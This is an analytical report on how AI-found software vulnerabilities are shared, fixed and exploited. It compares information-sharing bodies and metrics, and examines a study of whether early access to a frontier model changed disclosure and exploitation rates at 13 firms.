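Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which banks, hospitals or local governments warn one another about attacks. Some, including MS-ISAC for American state and local governments, have staff on duty around the clock. They can send members lists of hostile addresses that security software loads automatically, so they can act within hours once they have something to send. But they reach only their members, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership after losing its federal funding in 2025, which is likely to exclude some of the smallest towns.

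Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum is well suited to warning other developers that a banned attacker may try their models next, but hospitals and utilities are not members.

A centre for AI incidents could connect the two groups. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed one in July 2025, called the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would pass developers' reports to specialist groups with prepared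 responses. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two US agencies that would run it can require companies to report.

Each extra organisation that handles a warning also adds delay. Suppose the provider takes two hours to check an alert, a national centre takes four to assess it, an ISAC takes two to forward it and the hospital takes one to respond. The hospital acts after nine hours, or after three if the provider calls it directly. The provider should therefore call the hospital first, then send the centre the same warning. The centre can then warn other hospitals and find victims whom the provider could not identify.

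None of the cases described here shows an AI provider's warning reaching an operator within hours. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email. Providers and operators can find such delays before a real attack by sending a test warning on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to disconnect a server.

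## Judging whether the coordination works

A programme for sharing AI findings works if attackers break into fewer systems than they would have without it. Nobody can count the attacks a programme prevented, and victims often don't disclose attacks. Outsiders therefore have to judge a programme by what happens between the report of a flaw and the installation of the patch.

### Six measures and their weaknesses

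| Measure | Definition | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of assessed reports that describe a real flaw | The finder and the maintainers |
| Time to fix | Days from the private report to a released patch | The finder, the maintainers and any coordinator |
| Time to install | Days from the released patch to a confirmed repair on each system | Operators, and companies that scan or update their systems |
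| Early exploitation | Share of flaws that attackers used before a patch existed | Security companies, and bodies such as CISA that list exploited flaws |
| Failed repairs | Share of patches that left the flaw open or caused an outage | Maintainers and operators |
| Gap by size | Each measure above, separately for large and small organisations | Mostly scanning companies, for their own customers |

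Accuracy depends on which findings count as real. For example, most of Claude's reviewed findings were genuine flaws, but many were less serious than Claude had rated them. A finder can also raise its accuracy by reporting only the findings it is most sure of.

An average time to fix, like Anthropic's figure of two weeks, usually leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose maintainers fix four of ten reported flaws after 10, 12, 14 and 16 days, and the other six are still open after 150 days. The average for the fixed flaws is 13 days, although most of the reports have waited five months. A survival curve avoids this problem by plotting the share of flaws still open after each number of days. Even then, a vendor can get a flaw counted as fixed too early by releasing a partial patch.

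Scanning companies have the best data on whether organisations install patches. Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion anonymised repair records for its annual breach report (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Verizon studied over 13,000 organisations in 2025. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. Other flaws probably take longer, because organisations have most reason to fix those already under attack. An organisation can make its own figures look better by leaving neglected servers out of the scan.

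Researchers define early exploitation differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a public patch existed. Other researchers call it a zero-day if attackers used it before its CVE entry was published. If maintainers quietly release a patch on 1 March, attacks begin on 10 March and the CVE appears on 20 March, the flaw is a zero-day only under the second definition. Both definitions count only attacks that somebody notices, so a vendor that doesn't look for attacks will seem to have few zero-days.

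Failed repairs are easy to miss. PHP's November update corrected a gap left by the October fix, but that gap would appear in a simple count of CVEs as one more flaw found and fixed. Outages are hard to attribute to a particular patch, as the arguments over the November outages showed.

A comparison of patching times by organisation size depends on whether it counts machines or organisations. If a bank patches 900 servers in seven days and 100 clinics with one server each take 90 days, the median is seven days across servers and 90 days across organisations. Clinics that cannot afford a scanning service won't appear in the scanning companies' data.

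### What early access did at 13 firms

The most detailed test of early access is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database, and matched them to the firms whose products they affect. He used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to identify which flaws had been exploited.

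The firms with access are Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Adding Russian firms to the comparison makes almost no difference, because they contribute only ten flaws. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It ends in May because some of them may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June.

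The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms with access to the change at other firms over the same months. It assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups without Glasswing. For each firm and month, Mosk estimates:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

Here *N* is the number of flaws published in the firm's products that month. The firm effect covers lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect covers anything that affects all firms at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or by about 36 flaws per firm each month. A test suited to so few firms gives a range of about 40% to 240% for the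 increase.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.92 percentage points from 1.42% | Down 0.61 from 1.64%; could be chance |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.78 from 1.73%; could be chance | Down 1.24 from 1.89% |
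| Share already exploited at publication | Down 0.85 from 1.20% | Down 0.87 from 1.42% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases | No clear change |

Many of the extra flaws were serious. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the number that a stranger could exploit over a network without a password doubled. The increase did not come from an old backlog. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not rise.

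Vendors also seem to have kept up with outside reports. Mosk used 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% at Glasswing firms. The evidence on the share of flaws they fixed within 90 days is weaker, with an estimated gain of 13 percentage points and a margin of error of about 42 points either way. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to ship fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' products.

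The data cover only flaws that were eventually fixed and published, so they leave out any that the firms have yet to fix and publish. There may be many of these, because the 13 firms published roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks.

Access to the model also affected researchers outside the firms. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese firms' code. Some of the decline may continue a trend that began before the launch. If the shift is real, smaller vendors without the model are getting more reports.

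### Are these the right firms to compare?

The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic's ban meant they could not have joined Glasswing. But they are much smaller, and the two with the most flaws, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. The table gives Mosk's average monthly count of flaws for some of the firms.

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
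|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Glasswing) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft (Glasswing) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple (Glasswing) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation (Glasswing) | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| TOTOLINK (Chinese) | 23 | 72 | 41 |
| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |

Some changes in the Chinese numbers are unrelated to security. VulDB, an independent body that assigns many of these firms' CVE numbers, issued 172 for Chinese products in April but only 18 in July. That drop makes the Glasswing firms' rise look larger. But Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules, and the Chinese total still rose from 157 flaws a month in the six months before the launch to 193 after it.

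The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for measuring attacks. The first evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in their products appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, whereas for Glasswing firms it usually appears by the day of publication. In Mosk's main window, only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products had evidence of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms.

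The large non-Chinese firms are more similar, but some may have had the model from the start. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations in April without naming them. If Oracle was one of them, the 40% estimate is too low. Oracle's later surge could reflect the June expansion, another company's model or both. The short window also matters, because the effect grew after the first two months even in the comparison with Chinese firms.

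### Other causes that fit the timing

Comparing American and Chinese firms does not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview, because American firms could also use other models released in the same months that Chinese firms could not. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and VulnCheck quotes Mozilla as saying that its Firefox team had used frontier models around the clock since then. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. More people may also have become interested in looking for bugs, according to an earlier Epoch AI (2026) analysis.

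Mosk tests some of these explanations. Repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened in April 2025 shows no effect, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. Allowing for a separate jump when Opus 4.6 came out reduces the Mythos effect from about 120% to 63%.

Credits for finding the flaws also suggest that the rise has more than one cause. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four to 32 per firm each month, as they should if early access helps. But flaws credited to individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from 11 to 33, and those people could use only public models. The firms' own teams account for about a third of the total rise.

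Early access very probably increased disclosures, since the firms themselves found eight times as many vulnerabilities. But a fairer summary of the effect is an increase of between 40% and 120%, rather than a doubling caused by Mythos alone.

### When the share falls but the attacks do not

The fall of about two thirds in the share of flaws exploited within a month may overstate the drop in danger, because the share also falls when more flaws are published. In an invented example, a group of vendors starts with 400 published flaws a month, and attackers exploit six of them.

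| Illustrative case | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.50% |
| After, with the same attacks | 880 | 6 | 0.68% |
| After, with fewer attacks | 880 | 4 | 0.45% |
| After, with more attacks | 880 | 9 | 1.02% |

In the second row, the share falls by 55% although attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before. In the last row, it falls by about a third although the number of exploited flaws rises by half. If disclosures grow by a factor of *g* and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by 1 − 1/*g*.

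A growth factor of 2.2 would explain a fall of 55%, compared with the 65% that Mosk estimated. His alternative method, which gives more weight to the largest firms, gives a factor of about 3.1, enough to explain a fall of 68%. The larger denominator can therefore explain nearly all of the decline relative to Chinese firms, and Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution.

In the comparison with non-Chinese firms, a real improvement could explain more of the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms had risen by at least two thirds in that period, which alone would cut the share by about 40%, but Mosk estimated a fall of 66% over three months. Fewer attacks or chance could account for the rest. His estimate for the number of exploited flaws is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%.

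The share of known flaws that are zero-days falls almost automatically when firms scan more code, because scanning usually finds flaws with no known attack, while many zero-days are discovered when someone detects an attack. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. But the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably developed most of those used between April and September before the launch, so a drop would take longer than six months to show.

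The extra repairs may still be valuable. Each removes a flaw that an attacker might have found later, provided users install the patch.

### What other counts of attacks show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's September analysis, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), is less reassuring. Attackers exploited roughly 18 flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, and flaws that attackers began using only after a patch or disclosure rose from about 2.5 a month to seven.

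Other security companies found less change.

| Source | Flaws covered | Change in published flaws | Change in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosk | Products of 13 Glasswing firms, to May 2026 | Up by two thirds or more | No clear change |
| Mascellino, on Google's data | All vendors, January to August 2026 | From 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | Up about 70% on the 2025 monthly average |
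| VulnCheck | All vendors, first half of 2026 | Up 45% on the previous half-year | Up 10% |
| Rapid7 | High and critical flaws, second quarter of 2026 | Double the number a year earlier | Roughly steady at 40 |

The VulnCheck figures (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*) show the denominator effect. More flaws came under attack, but the number of published flaws grew faster, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to published ones fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier (VulnCheck, 2026, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). Rapid7 (2026) also concluded that disclosures had surged and exploitation had not.

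Google's count differs from the others partly because it includes August, when zero-days jumped to 22, while the others stopped counting by June. Without August, Google's monthly average for 2026 would be a little over nine, not far above the eight of 2025.

The lists of exploited flaws also differ in size. For the first half of 2026, CISA's catalogue had 82 new entries, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239, and VulnCheck had 495. An assessor who measures one programme using CISA's list and another using VulnCheck's could see a sixfold difference caused only by the choice of list.

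All of these sources show the number of published flaws rising, though Flashpoint puts the increase in the first half of 2026 at only 8%. None shows attackers exploiting more than a small fraction of the flaws. Google and VulnCheck both found signs that attackers are moving faster. In Garrity's data, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Some of that drop may come from the large number of new flaws, which lowers the average age of the flaws under attack.

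It is not yet clear whether AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others. Google's team judged that 50% of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, but thought this largely reflected where researchers point their agents. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of flaws Google rates high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, still only 3% of the total. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate.

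Disclosure is still risky despite that low rate. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication. Greig reports that five more groups followed within a week.

Attackers also concentrate on products that the Glasswing firms mostly don't make. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Fewer attacks on Microsoft or Apple products would therefore be weak evidence that a clinic's WordPress site was safer. None of these sources measured how fast anyone installed the extra patches of 2026.

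### A scorecard for one programme

An outsider can fill in the following scorecard from public information. The last column covers Project Glasswing, including Anthropic's own open-source scanning, as of November 2026.

| Entry | Where to look | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Members, and when each got access | Provider's and members' announcements | Launch partners named; full list not published |
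| Accuracy according to the finder | Provider's dashboard | 94% of reviewed findings |
| Accuracy according to maintainers | Projects' own posts | Not published overall; curl confirmed 5 of 45 reports as vulnerabilities |
| Reports with a known fix | Provider's dashboard | 629 of 5,087 |
| Time to fix, including open reports | Dated entries in the public ledger | Not published |
| Flaws that members fixed in their own products | Vendors' advisories | Not published |
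| Time to install | Scanning companies' reports | Not published |
| Exploited before a fix existed | CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues | Not published; VulnCheck found two of 442 CVEs exploited at any time |
| Patches that failed or caused outages | Later advisories and operators' reports | Not published |
| Results for large and small organisations | Scanning companies' reports | Not published |

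Some of the gaps are not Anthropic's fault, since it cannot see whether a hospital has installed a patch. But it surveyed its partners about how many flaws they had found, and it could use the same survey to ask how many they had fixed. If Anthropic also published the members' names and starting dates, researchers could build cleaner comparison groups than Mosk could, though a small utility may have good reason to stay anonymous.

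Other providers' scorecards would have different gaps. An outsider could use Trail of Bits' tally to fill in the number of merged fixes for OpenAI's Patch the Planet, but not for Google's CodeMender, because Google has not published how many CodeMender patches OSS-Fuzz projects accept.

The most useful addition would be a table that groups reports by the month the provider sent them and shows how many have been fixed. If maintainers had fixed 30 of May's 100 reports after 90 days but only 20 of July's 100, repairs would be slowing, even if the total number of patches kept rising. Providers could publish this table without revealing flaws that are still secret, and those that track their own deadlines already have the dates. Until they do, outsiders can make a rough version for Anthropic by saving its ledger each month and counting how many older entries it has since marked as fixed.
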